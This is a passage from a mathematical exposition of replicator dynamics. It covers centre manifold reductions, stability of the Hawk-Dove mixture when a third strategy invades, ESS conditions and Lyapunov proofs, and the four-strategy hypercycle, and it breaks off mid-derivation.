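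At x = 0.1, the curves for C = 0 and C = 1 are only about 2 × 10⁻²² apart, and the gap shrinks faster than any power of x as x approaches zero. Bodnar (2026), in *Centre Manifold Theorem*, notes that the gap between any two centre manifolds shrinks this way. A second centre manifold satisfies the equation for h exactly, so by the approximation theorem its difference from the first is smaller than every power of x near the origin.

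All centre manifolds of an equilibrium therefore have the same power series, up to the order that the system's smoothness allows. Their reduced equations have the same first non-zero term, so they give the same answer about stability. Even if every term is zero, the choice of manifold does not affect the answer, because a continuous change of coordinates turns any of the reduced equations into any other near the equilibrium.

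The ambiguity comes from the usual existence proof, which changes the nonlinear terms away from the equilibrium and then finds the unique centre manifold of the changed system. Bonckaert (2006), in *Central Manifolds, Normal Forms*, points out that a different change can produce a different manifold. His example is x' = x², y' = −y. Every orbit to the left of the origin, where the slow motion is inwards, is part of some centre manifold, but to the right, where the slow motion is outwards, the x-axis is the only possibility.

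The power series may not converge. For x' = −x³, y' = −y + x², the series begins x² + 2x⁴ + 8x⁶ + 48x⁸, and its coefficients grow so fast that it diverges at every x except zero. This example is an exercise in *Center manifolds*, a set of lecture notes based on Carr's book. A stability calculation needs only the first few terms, and the approximation theorem guarantees that they are accurate near the origin whether or not the series converges.

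### The calculation in four steps

With one slow variable x and one fast variable y, the procedure is as follows.

1. Separate the variables. Use the eigenvectors of the Jacobian as coordinate axes, so that x' has no linear terms and the only linear term in y' is a negative multiple of y.
2. Write the fast variable as a power series in the slow one, y = h₂x² + h₃x³ + ….
3. Work out y' from the series by the chain rule and again from the equation for y', and match the coefficients of each power of x.
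4. Substitute the series into the equation for x' and read the order and sign of the first non-zero term, as in a two-strategy game.

If there are several fast variables, each has its own series. When there are two slow variables, as in the four-strategy hypercycle, the reduced system is two-dimensional and step 4 needs other methods.

The first few coefficients of the centre manifold are sometimes not enough to determine stability. An example in *Center manifolds* has the system x' = x²y³, y' = −2y − y³ + 2x³. Matching coefficients up to x² shows only that y has no quadratic term, so the sign of x' is still unknown. The next order gives y = x³ and x' = x¹¹ to leading order. The origin is therefore unstable, but x takes about a billion time units to grow from 0.1 to 0.2.

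### M invades

In the Hawk-Dove game with M, the slow variable is M's share y and the fast variable is the Hawk excess z. The linear part of z' is (y − z)/2, which depends on both variables. It is zero on the line z = y, which is the direction of the eigenvector for eigenvalue zero. To separate the variables, we replace z with w = z − y, which measures the distance from this line and satisfies w' = −w/2 plus second-order terms. This completes step 1.

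For step 2, let w = ky² + …, so that z = y + ky² + …. The leading terms of the equation for M's share are then

y' = y(−y + 2y) = y².

The coefficient of y² is positive, so the Hawk-Dove mixture is unstable and M invades. The direction z = y is enough to show this, because k affects only the higher-order terms.

Step 3 finds a more accurate curve by comparing two expressions for z'. The chain rule gives z' = y' = y² to leading order, and the full equation for z' gives (1 − k)y²/2. These agree if k = −1, so the centre manifold is z = y − y² + …, and the reduced equation is y' = y² − 5y³ + ….

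M invades because it changes the balance between Hawks and Doves. A Hawk earns 2 against each M-player it meets, while a Dove earns nothing. Hawks therefore increase until the extra fights among them cancel this gain. A population with more Hawks has a lower average payoff, but M earns 1/2 against both Hawks and Doves, so this doesn't reduce its payoff. The following payoffs are for a population in which M's share is 2%.

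| Hawks among residents | Hawk | Dove | Residents' average | M | M's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (mix held fixed) | 0.530 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.490 | −0.020 |
| 51.96% (on the centre manifold) | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.018 |

If M appears at 1% in an exact half-and-half mixture, its share falls at first, as the fixed-mix calculation predicts. The fall lasts about 1.4 time units and removes only 0.6% of the M-players. By then the Hawk excess is large enough to reverse the fall. M is back at 1% after about 3.2 time units and reaches 2% after nearly 60, so its negative initial growth rate does not mean that it is dying out.

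The invasion eventually eliminates the Doves. Once Hawks outnumber Doves, they continue to do so, because Hawks earn more than Doves at equal numbers whenever M is present. While Hawks outnumber Doves, M-players also earn more than Doves. The population converges to 4/7 Hawks and 3/7 M-players, who all earn 2/7, compared with 1/2 for everyone in the original mixture.

### The general rule

Other third strategies that tie with the half-and-half mixture lead to the same leading equations with different coefficients:

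z' = (cy − 2z)/4 and y' = y(by + az).

Each coefficient follows from the payoff table:

- a is 2 plus M's payoff against Hawks minus its payoff against Doves. The 2 is there because a Hawk excess of z lowers the residents' average by about 2z.
- b is M's payoff against itself minus the average payoff of the half-and-half residents against M.
- c is a Hawk's payoff against M minus a Dove's payoff against M.

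In the game above, a = 2, b = −1 and c = 2. The slow direction is z = cy/2, and along it

y' = (b + ac/2)y² + ….

The Hawk-Dove mixture is asymptotically stable if b + ac/2 is negative and unstable if it is positive. The term b is the direct effect of M's share on M's advantage, and ac/2 is the effect through the changed mix of Hawks and Doves. Holding the mix fixed leaves out ac/2. In each of the following games M still earns 1/2 against both residents, so a is 2.

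| Payoffs against M to Hawk, Dove, M | b | ac/2 | b + ac/2 | Hawk-Dove mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | unstable |
| 2, 0, −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | part of a line of equilibria |
| 2, 0, −2 | −3 | 2 | −1 | asymptotically stable |
| 0, 2, 3/2 | 1/2 | −2 | −3/2 | asymptotically stable |

With the payoffs 0, 2 and 3/2, the fixed-mix calculation is wrong in the opposite direction. Since b is positive, it predicts that M will invade, but M dies out because it benefits Doves more than Hawks and the extra Doves raise the residents' average payoff. The ESS condition for such a mixture is related to this rule but stricter, as the next section shows.

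Similar sums appear in other fields when an invader alters the population it enters. Bodnar analyses a model of cancer treatment with CAR-T cells, which are immune cells modified to attack tumours. At the critical dose, the CAR-T cells kill tumour cells exactly as fast as a small tumour can grow. The next-order term combines crowding among tumour cells with the tumour's effect on the immune cells, which it recruits and inactivates. The tumour-free state is unstable at this dose only if inactivation outweighs recruitment and crowding combined.

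### Two errors in published reductions

A reduction also gives the wrong answer if it keeps the fast variable. *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (2018) makes this mistake in a game with peer exclusion, where excluders contribute to a public good and pay to shut defectors out of it. At a critical cost of exclusion, the eigenvalues at full defection are zero for excluders and negative for cooperators, so the slow variable is the excluders' share z. The paper instead treats z as a function of the cooperators' share, which is the fast variable, and concludes that full defection is stable because cooperators die out.

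In a population without cooperators, the excluders' share obeys

z' = (N − 1)kz²(1 − z),

where N is the group size and k the cost of excluding one defector. The right-hand side is positive, so excluders invade and full defection is unstable. As excluders spread, they have fewer defectors to exclude, and their costs fall. In groups of five with k = 0.4, they grow from 1% to 2% of the population in about 32 time units.

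The other error concerns variables that cannot be negative. If b + ac/2 is negative, the reduced equation for M has a negative quadratic term, which gives asymptotic stability only because M's share is never below zero. Bodnar notes that the reduction theorem still holds when the dynamics are restricted to part of the space, such as y ≥ 0.

Chen and Szolnoki (2018), in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, overlook this restriction in a model of a shared natural resource. They consider the critical case in which the resource's growth rate r equals the rate at which law-abiding users harvest it. If all users obey the rules, the stock y satisfies

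y' = −ry²/R,

where R is the largest stock the environment can support. They call the state with no resource left unstable, which would be right if y could take either sign. But a stock cannot be negative, so it falls towards zero from any positive level, and the depleted state is asymptotically stable. As at the all-Hawk corner, the decline is slow: with r = 0.5, the stock takes 200 time units to fall from 1% to 0.5% of its maximum.

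### When the sum is zero

If M earns −1 against itself and the other payoffs stay as in the first game, b + ac/2 is zero. The next step in a general system would be to compute the cubic term, but every higher term in this game is also zero.

Payoffs in a matrix game are linear in the shares, so Hawks and Doves earn the same along a straight line through the mixture. On this line, M's payoff minus theirs is exactly (b + ac/2)y. If the coefficient is zero, all three strategies earn the same everywhere on the line, so every state on it is an equilibrium.

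When M earns −1 against itself, there is a line of equilibria with (1 + y)/2 Hawks, (1 − 3y)/2 Doves and a share y of M, for y from 0 to 1/3. At y = 0.1, for example, the shares are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1, and everyone earns 0.35. The line is a centre manifold, and the reduced equation on it is exactly y' = 0, so by the reduction theorem the Hawk-Dove mixture is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. A small group of M-players neither spreads nor disappears, and the population settles at a nearby equilibrium. Similar lines of equilibria occur in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

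Bonckaert gives a more general result for two-variable systems whose equations are analytic, meaning they equal their power series near the equilibrium. A one-dimensional centre manifold in such a system is either a curve of equilibria or a curve on which some term of the reduced equation is non-zero. In general that term can have any order from the second upwards, but when a third strategy enters the Hawk-Dove mixture in a matrix game, it can only be the quadratic term.

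With nonlinear payoffs, a higher-order term can determine stability. In the game with the line of equilibria, adding −y² to M's payoff would give y' = −y³ to leading order and make the Hawk-Dove mixture asymptotically stable.

The line also disappears under almost any small change in the payoffs. Zeeman's classification of three-strategy games left out such non-robust cases. According to *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015), later work completed the classification by adding them.

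### Sotomayor's theorem

Many published models reach the quadratic coefficient through a theorem of the Brazilian mathematician Jorge Sotomayor. It describes what happens when a change in a parameter μ moves an eigenvalue through zero. Suppose the dynamics are x' = F(x, μ), and at a critical value of μ the Jacobian has a single zero eigenvalue and no others with zero real part. Let v be the eigenvector for this eigenvalue and w the corresponding eigenvector of the transposed Jacobian. Then v points in the slow direction, and taking the product with w picks out the slow part of a motion. A transcritical bifurcation, like the one at the all-Hawk corner, occurs if at the critical value

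w·F_μ = 0, w·(DF_μ v) ≠ 0 and w·D²F(v, v) ≠ 0.

The vector F_μ is the derivative of F with respect to the parameter. When the parameter affects the growth of a rare strategy, w·F_μ is automatically zero, because an absent strategy stays absent whatever the payoffs. The matrix DF_μ is the derivative of the Jacobian with respect to the parameter. The condition on it ensures that the eigenvalue crosses zero at a non-zero rate. D²F(v, v) is the second derivative of F along the slow direction.

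In the coordinates (y, z), the Hawk-Dove game with M has v = (1, c/2) and w = (1, 0). Then w·D²F(v, v) = 2b + ac, which is twice the number in the stability rule. The term ac appears because v includes the response of the Hawk-Dove mix.

*Analysis of dynamic evolution process of the N-player division of labor game* (Yuan, Meng and Alzahrani, 2023) checks these conditions in a model of bacteria. Cooperators produce a shared good, toxin producers harm the other two types, and cheaters do neither. Making the toxin reduces a producer's payoff by β. With the parameters in one example, rare cooperators can invade a population of toxin producers when β exceeds 0.03.

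Yuan and colleagues use the shares of cooperators and toxin producers as coordinates. As a few cooperators enter, they replace toxin producers, so the slow direction is (1, −1). At β = 0.03, w·D²F(v, v) is −2.9. The quadratic coefficient is half of this, so the cooperators' share x obeys x' = −1.45x² to leading order. The toxin producers are therefore asymptotically stable at the critical cost. If we counted only the second derivative with respect to x, the coefficient would be −2.92. The difference of 1.47 comes from the falling share of toxin producers, just as ac/2 comes from the changing mix of Hawks and Doves.

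The coefficient also determines the cooperators' equilibrium share just above the critical cost. Near this cost, x' is about x(β − 0.03 − 1.45x), which has a stable equilibrium at x = (β − 0.03)/1.45. At β = 0.05, cooperators settle at about 1.4% of the population. Their share grows gradually as the cost rises.

*The effect of "fear" on two species competition* (2022) applies the theorem to an ecological model in which fear of one species slows another's growth. Suppose each species limits its own growth with strength 1 and its competitor's with strength 0.8, and the frightened species has an intrinsic growth rate of 1. At the point where the frightening species can just invade, its quadratic coefficient is −1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.36 without fear and −1 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.12 with a fear effect of 0.6. Fear therefore makes the equilibrium with only the frightened species unstable at the critical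 point, although the frightening species' direct effect on itself has not changed.

When the coefficient is positive, a small change in payoffs can have a large effect. In the first game with M, let M earn 1/2 + ε against Hawks and Doves. Near the mixture, its share y then obeys y' = y(ε + y) to leading order. At ε = −0.01 the eigenvalues are −0.01 and −1/2, so the Hawk-Dove mixture is linearly stable. But an unstable equilibrium exists at an M share of 0.99%, and a slightly larger group of M-players can invade and eliminate the Doves. As ε rises to zero, the unstable equilibrium moves into the Hawk-Dove mixture, and any number of M-players can then invade and eliminate the Doves.

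## Evolutionarily stable strategies with zero eigenvalues

Every ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, even if some of its eigenvalues are zero, so no centre-manifold calculation is needed once an equilibrium is known to be an ESS. Taylor and Jonker's eigenvalue theorem covers only regular ESSs, and they warned that it may fail for others, as it does at the all-Hawk corner. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund published a proof for every ESS in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1979). They added that Zeeman already had a proof; his appeared in 1980.

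A game from Etessami and Lochbihler (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, shows how little work this can take. One version has these payoffs:

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Strategy 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

When everyone uses strategy 1, the transversal eigenvalues are −2 for strategy 2 and 0 for strategy 3, so the linear test is inconclusive. Strategy 1 is still an ESS. The only alternatives that earn as much against strategy 1 as it earns against itself are mixtures of strategies 1 and 3. Against an alternative that plays strategy 3 with probability h, strategy 1 earns h² more than the alternative earns against itself.

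The growth of strategy 1 confirms the result:

x₁' = x₁(2x₁x₂ + x₃²).

The bracket is strategy 1's payoff minus the population's average payoff. It is positive whenever x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so strategy 1 takes over from any positive initial share. For a general ESS p, the corresponding quantity is p·Ax − x·Ax, the payoff p would earn in the population x minus the population's average payoff. The proof shows that this difference is positive at every state near p other than p itself.

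### The product of shares as a Lyapunov function

The Lyapunov function for an ESS p is the product

P(x) = x₁^(p₁) x₂^(p₂) … xₙ^(pₙ).

Strategies that p does not use have exponent zero and drop out. Its logarithm is the sum of pᵢ ln xᵢ, and ln xᵢ changes at the rate (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax. Since the pᵢ add up to one,

P' = P(p·Ax − x·Ax).

To complete the proof, we need to show that P has a strict maximum at p and that the bracket is positive at all other nearby states.

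Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund used a Lagrange multiplier to find the maximum of P, which requires all the derivatives ∂P/∂xᵢ = P pᵢ/xᵢ to be equal. This condition identifies the maximum if p uses every strategy. Zeeman wrote that the argument "does not work" for an ESS on the boundary. He gave no reason, but the condition fails, for example, when p is the first corner. Then P = x₁, whose derivatives are 1, 0, …, 0 everywhere, so they are never equal, although x₁ has its maximum at that corner.

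Zeeman instead followed P along the straight line from a state x towards p. If x contains all the strategies that p uses, the derivative of P in the direction p − x is

P [Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²/xᵢ + 1 − Σ xᵢ],

where both sums run over the strategies that p uses. Neither the first sum nor the remaining part, which is the total share of strategies that p does not use, can be negative. They are both zero only at p, so P increases all the way to p.

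The bracket p·Ax − x·Ax requires more care. Any state near p is a mixture x = (1 − ε)p + εq, in which a small group with composition q has joined the population. For such a state,

p·Ax − x·Ax = ε[(1 − ε)f(q) + εg(q)],

where f(q) = p·Ap − q·Ap and g(q) = p·Aq − q·Aq. By the ESS conditions, f is never negative, and g is positive wherever f is zero and q differs from p. For each q, the whole expression is therefore positive if ε is small enough.

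How small ε has to be depends on q. If g(q) = −1, ε must be below about 0.0099 when f(q) = 0.01 and below about 0.001 when f(q) = 0.001. A neighbourhood of p needs a single limit that works for every q. The 1979 proof extended the statement from each q to a neighbourhood without establishing such a limit, and Zeeman called the proof incomplete at this point.

In his repair, he considers only groups that lack at least one of p's strategies. This is enough because every state other than p lies on a line from p to such a group. These groups form a closed and bounded set that does not contain p. Near the groups with f = 0, g is positive by continuity, so the expression is positive for every ε between 0 and 1. On the rest of the set, f is positive and |g|/f has an upper bound M, so the expression is positive for any ε below 1/(1 + M). The limit 1/(1 + M) therefore works for all groups, which completes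 the proof.

Conversely, if p·Ax exceeds x·Ax at all other states x near p, then p satisfies both ESS conditions. In Hofbauer and Sigmund's version of the theorem, p is an ESS if and only if the product ∏ xᵢ^(pᵢ) is a strict local Lyapunov function for the replicator equation.

If an ESS uses every strategy, f is zero for every q, and the inequality holds throughout the simplex. Every population that starts with all strategies present then converges to the ESS. An interior equilibrium that is asymptotically stable but not an ESS may attract only some of these populations. Zeeman's example has payoff rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0). The equal mixture has eigenvalues (−1 ± i√2)/3 and is therefore asymptotically stable, but so is the population in which everyone uses strategy 1.

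### The ESS condition for the Hawk-Dove mixture

Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund remarked that this Lyapunov function is not special, and suggested that asymptotic stability might sometimes be better to study than the ESS. The two can differ greatly, as in the Hawk-Dove game with a third strategy M, where the reduction to the centre manifold showed that the half-and-half mixture is asymptotically stable if b + ac/2 is negative.

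Let y again be M's share, and let the Hawk share be (1 − y)/2 + w, so that w measures the excess of Hawks. Since M ties with the residents, f is zero for every group, and the inequality depends only on quadratic terms:

p·Ax − x·Ax = 2w² − (a + c)wy − by².

Completing the square gives

2[w − (a + c)y/4]² − [b + (a + c)²/8]y².

The mixture is therefore an ESS exactly when b + (a + c)²/8 is negative. In that case b + ac/2 is negative too, because it equals the first expression minus (a − c)²/8.

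| a | b | c | b + ac/2 | b + (a + c)²/8 | Hawk-Dove mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | unstable |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | ESS |
| 2 | 1/2 | −2 | −3/2 | 1/2 | asymptotically stable, not an ESS |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | asymptotically stable, not an ESS |

The two conditions use different values for the Hawk excess. Under the replicator equation, the Hawk excess settles near cy/2, which depends only on how M affects Hawks and Doves. The ESS condition must hold for every group of newcomers, including the group that does best, whose Hawk excess is (a + c)y/4. These values agree only if a = c.

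In that case the game is equivalent to a partnership game, in which both players always get the same payoff. For the first row of the table, adding 2 to all payoffs against Hawk and 1/2 to all payoffs against M makes the payoff matrix symmetric without changing the dynamics. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that an equilibrium is an ESS in partnership games exactly when it is asymptotically stable.

### Why a successful group can still die out

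The last row of the table corresponds, for example, to these payoffs:

| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove | against M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

Suppose a group with two Hawks for every M-player joins the half-and-half population and makes up 3% of the total. The population is now 50.5% Hawks, 48.5% Doves and 1% M-players. Hawks earn 0.475, Doves 0.495 and M-players 0.515, so the newcomers average 0.488 and the original residents 0.485. The group does better than the residents whatever the group's size, so the mixture is not an ESS.

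But the group's composition changes. M-players do well because there are extra Hawks, but Hawks earn less than anyone else, so the Hawk excess decays at a rate of about 1/2 and M's advantage shrinks with it. M's share rises by about 3% of its initial value in the first 2.7 time units, falls back to 1% after about 8, and then takes roughly another 100 to halve.

Taylor and Jonker gave the same explanation for their game with rows (2, 1, 5), (5, α, 0) and (1, 4, 3). At α = 1 the equilibrium is (15, 11, 9)/35, and they considered a group with 18 users of strategy 1 for every 17 users of strategy 2. When this group makes up a small share ε of the population, it earns about 0.02ε more than the residents. But within the group, strategy 2 earns more than strategy 1, so the population moves towards strategy 2 instead of towards the group's composition. The population then spirals in to the equilibrium.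 To keep its composition, the group would have to transfer some of the reproductive success of its strategy 2 members to the others.

Individuals who mix strategies do keep the composition fixed. In the Hawk-Dove game above, suppose each resident plays Hawk and Dove with equal probability, and each newcomer plays Hawk with probability 2/3 and M with probability 1/3. If newcomers breed true, their share x obeys

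x' = x²(1 − x)/9.

They invade, although they need about 456 time units to grow from 1% to 2%. Ross Cressman proved, as Hofbauer and Sigmund report, that a strategy p is an ESS exactly when the average strategy converges to p from nearby in every population of pure or mixed strategists that can produce p as its average. The ESS condition is stricter than stability requires in populations of pure strategists, but it is necessary and sufficient if all such mixed types are possible.

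In a three-strategy game, a boundary equilibrium can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS only if it has a zero eigenvalue. If an asymptotically stable boundary equilibrium is hyperbolic, the absent strategies earn strictly less than the residents. With at most two strategies in use, stability among the residents is equivalent to the ESS condition, so the equilibrium is a regular ESS. Bomze (1995), in *Lotka-Volterra equation and replicator dynamics*, completed a classification of three-strategy games by their patterns of orbits and listed attracting equilibria that are not ESSs. The isolated ones are all in the interior. On the boundary, every attracting equilibrium in his sample games is hyperbolic and therefore an ESS. But he gives only one sample payoff matrix for each pattern, and the Hawk-Dove game above has the same pattern as one of his samples but an attracting boundary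 equilibrium that is not an ESS.

### A pure equilibrium with two zero eigenvalues

Now suppose that everyone uses strategy 1 and that two absent strategies would each earn the same payoff as strategy 1. In the following game, p, q, r and s are positive payoffs, so p and q no longer stand for strategies.

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | p | q |
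| Strategy 2 | 0 | 0 | r |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | s | 0 |

Both transversal eigenvalues are zero. There is no fast variable to eliminate, so the reduction theorem does not simplify the problem.

If strategy 2 is the only rival to strategy 1, its share declines according to x₂' = −px₂²(1 − x₂). Strategy 3 alone declines in the same way, with q in place of p. But the two rivals earn r and s from each other, so they may do better when both are present.

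The average payoff affects both rivals' growth rates equally and cancels from the difference between them. This gives an exact law for their ratio:

(ln(x₃/x₂))' = sx₂ − rx₃.

The ratio x₃/x₂ rises when it is below s/r and falls when it is above. The ray x₃/x₂ = s/r is therefore invariant and attracts populations on either side of it.

Let σ be the rivals' combined share. On the ray, each rival earns rsσ/(r + s), while strategy 1 earns (pr + qs)σ/(r + s). Hence

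σ' = −[rs/(r + s)] (p/s + q/r − 1) σ²(1 − σ).

If p/s + q/r is less than 1, rivals on the ray spread from any positive share, so the equilibrium is unstable. If the sum is exactly 1, every state on the ray is an equilibrium.

If the sum exceeds 1, rivals on the ray die out, but a proof of stability must also cover populations that start away from it. Let θ be strategy 3's fraction of the rivals. The full equations are

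θ' = σθ(1 − θ)[s − (r + s)θ],

σ' = σ²(1 − σ)[(r + s)θ(1 − θ) − p(1 − θ) − qθ].

Both right-hand sides contain the factor σ. Removing it changes how fast a population moves along its orbit but not the orbit. On the new time scale, θ evolves independently of σ. If both rivals are present, θ approaches s/(r + s), its value on the ray.

The second bracket is negative at θ = 0, at θ = 1 and on the ray. If it is positive anywhere, θ stays there for only a limited amount of rescaled time. The rivals' share can therefore grow by at most a fixed factor, however small it starts, and then declines to zero, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

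### Comparing this rule with the ESS condition

All strategies earn 0 against strategy 1, so f is zero again and the ESS inequality contains only quadratic terms. Strategy 1 is an ESS if

px₂² + (p + q − r − s)x₂x₃ + qx₃² > 0

for all non-negative x₂ and x₃ that are not both zero. This is equivalent to (√p + √q)² > r + s. It implies the stability condition, since (r + s)(p/s + q/r) is at least (√p + √q)².

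| p, q, r, s | (√p + √q)² | r + s | p/s + q/r | Strategy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 4 | 9 | 8 | 1.25 | ESS |
| 2, 1, 9, 1 | 5.83 | 10 | 2.11 | asymptotically stable, not an ESS |
| 1, 1, 9, 2 | 4 | 11 | 0.61 | unstable |

In the second game, a group made up equally of the two rivals, strategies 2 and 3, earns 2.5 against itself, while strategy 1 earns 1.5 against the group. If each rival starts at 0.5% of the population, strategy 2 earns 0.045, strategy 1 earns 0.015 and strategy 3 earns 0.005. Strategy 2 spreads at first, but its payoff depends on strategy 3, which earns little from strategy 2 and becomes rarer. The rivals' combined share reaches about 1.29% after 44 time units and returns to 1% after roughly 100. The combined share can't grow by more than about 63%, whatever the starting ratio of the two rivals.

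In the third game, strategy 3 earns 2 instead of 1 from each strategy 2 player, and strategy 1 earns 1 instead of 2. Either strategy 2 or strategy 3 alone would take about 101 time units to fall from 1% to 0.5%. Together, in the proportion 9 : 2, they grow from 1% to 2% in about 80 time units. They eventually eliminate strategy 1 from every population that contains both of them, because θ always approaches its value on the ray, where strategies 2 and 3 spread.

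The invasion may be hard to recognise at first. If strategy 2 starts at 1% and strategy 3 at only 0.01%, their combined share falls for nearly 300 time units, to about 0.43%. Strategy 3 grows during this time, and the two rivals' combined share returns to its initial value after roughly 640 time units. Testing each rival separately or observing both only briefly would lead to the wrong conclusion about stability.

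### How many rivals to test together

Etessami and Lochbihler recount that Haigh's 1975 criterion for an ESS required a quadratic form like the one above to keep its sign for all deviations. Abakuks pointed out in 1980 that this is too strict if more than one absent strategy ties with the residents, because the shares of absent strategies cannot become negative.

For example, the game with p = 9 and q = r = s = 1 has the quadratic form 9x₂² + 8x₂x₃ + x₃², which is positive for all possible shares, so strategy 1 is an ESS. But the form is negative at x₂ = 0.01 and x₃ = −0.02, so the game fails Haigh's criterion, even though no population can have a negative share.

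Testing all pairs of rivals is not enough either. Etessami and Lochbihler constructed games from graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines. Each point is a strategy that earns 1 against the points joined to it and 0 against itself and all other points. A further strategy, a, earns 1 against itself and (k − 1)/k against each point, where k is a chosen whole number. The points also earn 1 against a, so they all tie with it. (Two auxiliary strategies, which earn nothing against a, prevent the game from having any other ESS.)

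A group of m points that are all joined to one another, in equal numbers, earns (m − 1)/m against itself. For k = 3, a earns 2/3 against any group of points:

- a single point earns 0 against itself, and a joined pair earns 1/2, so both fail;
- three mutually joined points earn 2/3, the same as a, so a is not an ESS if the graph contains such a trio;
- four mutually joined points earn 3/4 and invade.

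In general, a is an ESS exactly when the graph has no group of k mutually joined points. Deciding whether a large graph has such a group is a standard hard problem in computer science, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can check in polynomial time whether an arbitrary strategy in an arbitrary matrix game is an ESS. Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, showed that deciding whether a game has any ESS at all is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice that withstands every reply?" and is believed to be larger than NP. Conitzer adds that games in practice may have extra structure that makes the problem easier.

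Checking whether an equilibrium is an ESS can be hard when two or more absent strategies earn exactly as much as the residents. Each such tie gives a zero transversal eigenvalue, and the number of groups of tied strategies to check can grow exponentially with the number of these eigenvalues. With at most one tie, the signs of a short list of determinants determine whether the equilibrium is an ESS, and a computer can calculate them quickly.

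## The four-strategy hypercycle: an imaginary pair that cubic effects settle

In a matrix game, an isolated equilibrium in the interior of the simplex can be degenerate only if it has purely imaginary eigenvalues. The standard example with four strategies is the hypercycle, a ring of types in which each helps its neighbour to replicate.

The hypercycle comes from research on the origin of life. Manfred Eigen proposed it in 1971 and developed it with Peter Schuster. As Sigmund recounts, they were studying molecules such as RNA that copy themselves in a well-stirred reactor. If the molecules replicate independently at different rates, all but one kind disappear, along with the information they carry. Eigen and Schuster looked for networks in which several kinds survive together, and one such network was a closed ring of mutual help.

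As a game, the four-member hypercycle has these payoffs:

| Payoff to | against 0 | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Strategy 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strategy i earns 4xᵢ₊₁, where strategy 0 follows strategy 3. The numbering from 0 to 3 and the factor of 4 are Zeeman's. The only interior equilibrium is the centre, where each strategy has a quarter of the population and earns 1.

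### Three coordinates for the four shares

The calculations are shortest in terms of three differences:

y = x₀ + x₂ − x₁ − x₃, z₁ = x₀ − x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₃.

All three are zero at the centre. The average payoff is 4(x₀ + x₂)(x₁ + x₃), which equals 1 − y², so the replicator equation is

xᵢ' = xᵢ(4xᵢ₊₁ − 1 + y²).

Adding and subtracting these four equations gives

y' = −y + 4z₁z₂ + y³,

z₁' = z₂ + y(z₂ − z₁) + y²z₁,

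z₂' = −z₁ + y(z₁ + z₂) + y²z₂.

The linear parts are −y, z₂ and −z₁, so the eigenvalues are −1, i and −i. The difference y between the two opposite pairs decays, while z₁ and z₂ rotate with period 2π.

For example, with shares 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25 for strategies 0 to 3, the payoffs are 1, 0.8, 1 and 1.2. The surplus of strategy 0 helps strategy 3, which therefore grows and in turn helps strategy 2. The surplus travels round the ring in this way, producing the rotation, but the linear approximation does not determine whether it shrinks as it travels.

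The imaginary pair also occurs when the four payoffs differ. Suppose strategy i earns kᵢ > 0 against strategy i + 1. Let S be the sum of the products kᵢxᵢ₊₁, and define weighted shares wᵢ₊₁ = kᵢxᵢ₊₁/S. The growth rates of wᵢ and wⱼ then differ by S(wᵢ₊₁ − wⱼ₊₁), so the weighted shares follow a hypercycle with equal payoffs, but S times as fast. If strategy 0 earns only 2 against strategy 1, for example, the equilibrium has 40% of strategy 1 and 20% of each of the others, and its eigenvalues are −0.8 and ±0.8i. Stability with equal payoffs therefore implies stability for every four-member hypercycle, a result that Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund stated in 1979.

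### Zeeman's proof with the product of shares

The product V = x₀x₁x₂x₃ has its maximum at the centre, where it equals 1/256. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the four shares. The payoffs add up to 4 and the average payoff enters four times, so

V' = V[4 − 4(1 − y²)] = 4Vy².

V therefore never decreases, which makes the centre Lyapunov stable. But its rate of change is zero whenever y = 0, not just at the centre. The centre is not an ESS for the same reason: an ESS would need the quantity p·Ax − x·Ax from the ESS theorem to be positive at every other nearby state, and here it equals y².

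To complete the proof, Zeeman showed that orbits cannot stay in the plane y = 0. If z₁ and z₂ are both non-zero, y' = 4z₁z₂ is non-zero and the orbit crosses the plane at once. If only z₂ is non-zero, then z₁' = z₂, so z₁ becomes non-zero and then y does too. The same argument applies if only z₁ is non-zero, as in the population with shares 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25. There y = 0 and y' = 0, but z₂ falls at the rate 0.1, so the second derivative of y is 4 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.04 and the orbit leaves the plane.

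LaSalle's principle then shows that the centre is asymptotically stable. V never falls below its starting value, so an interior orbit cannot approach the boundary, where V = 0. Every population in which all four strategies are present therefore converges to the centre, not only those that start near it.

Unlike the proof, which relies on V, reduction to the centre manifold shows how fast this happens and works even when nobody knows a Lyapunov function.

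### The centre manifold is a surface

There is one fast variable, y, and there are two variables, z₁ and z₂, whose eigenvalues have zero real part. The centre manifold is a surface y = h(z₁, z₂) that touches the plane y = 0 at the centre. Its power series starts with quadratic terms:

y = αz₁² + βz₁z₂ + γz₂² + ….

To leading order z₁' = z₂ and z₂' = −z₁, so the chain rule gives

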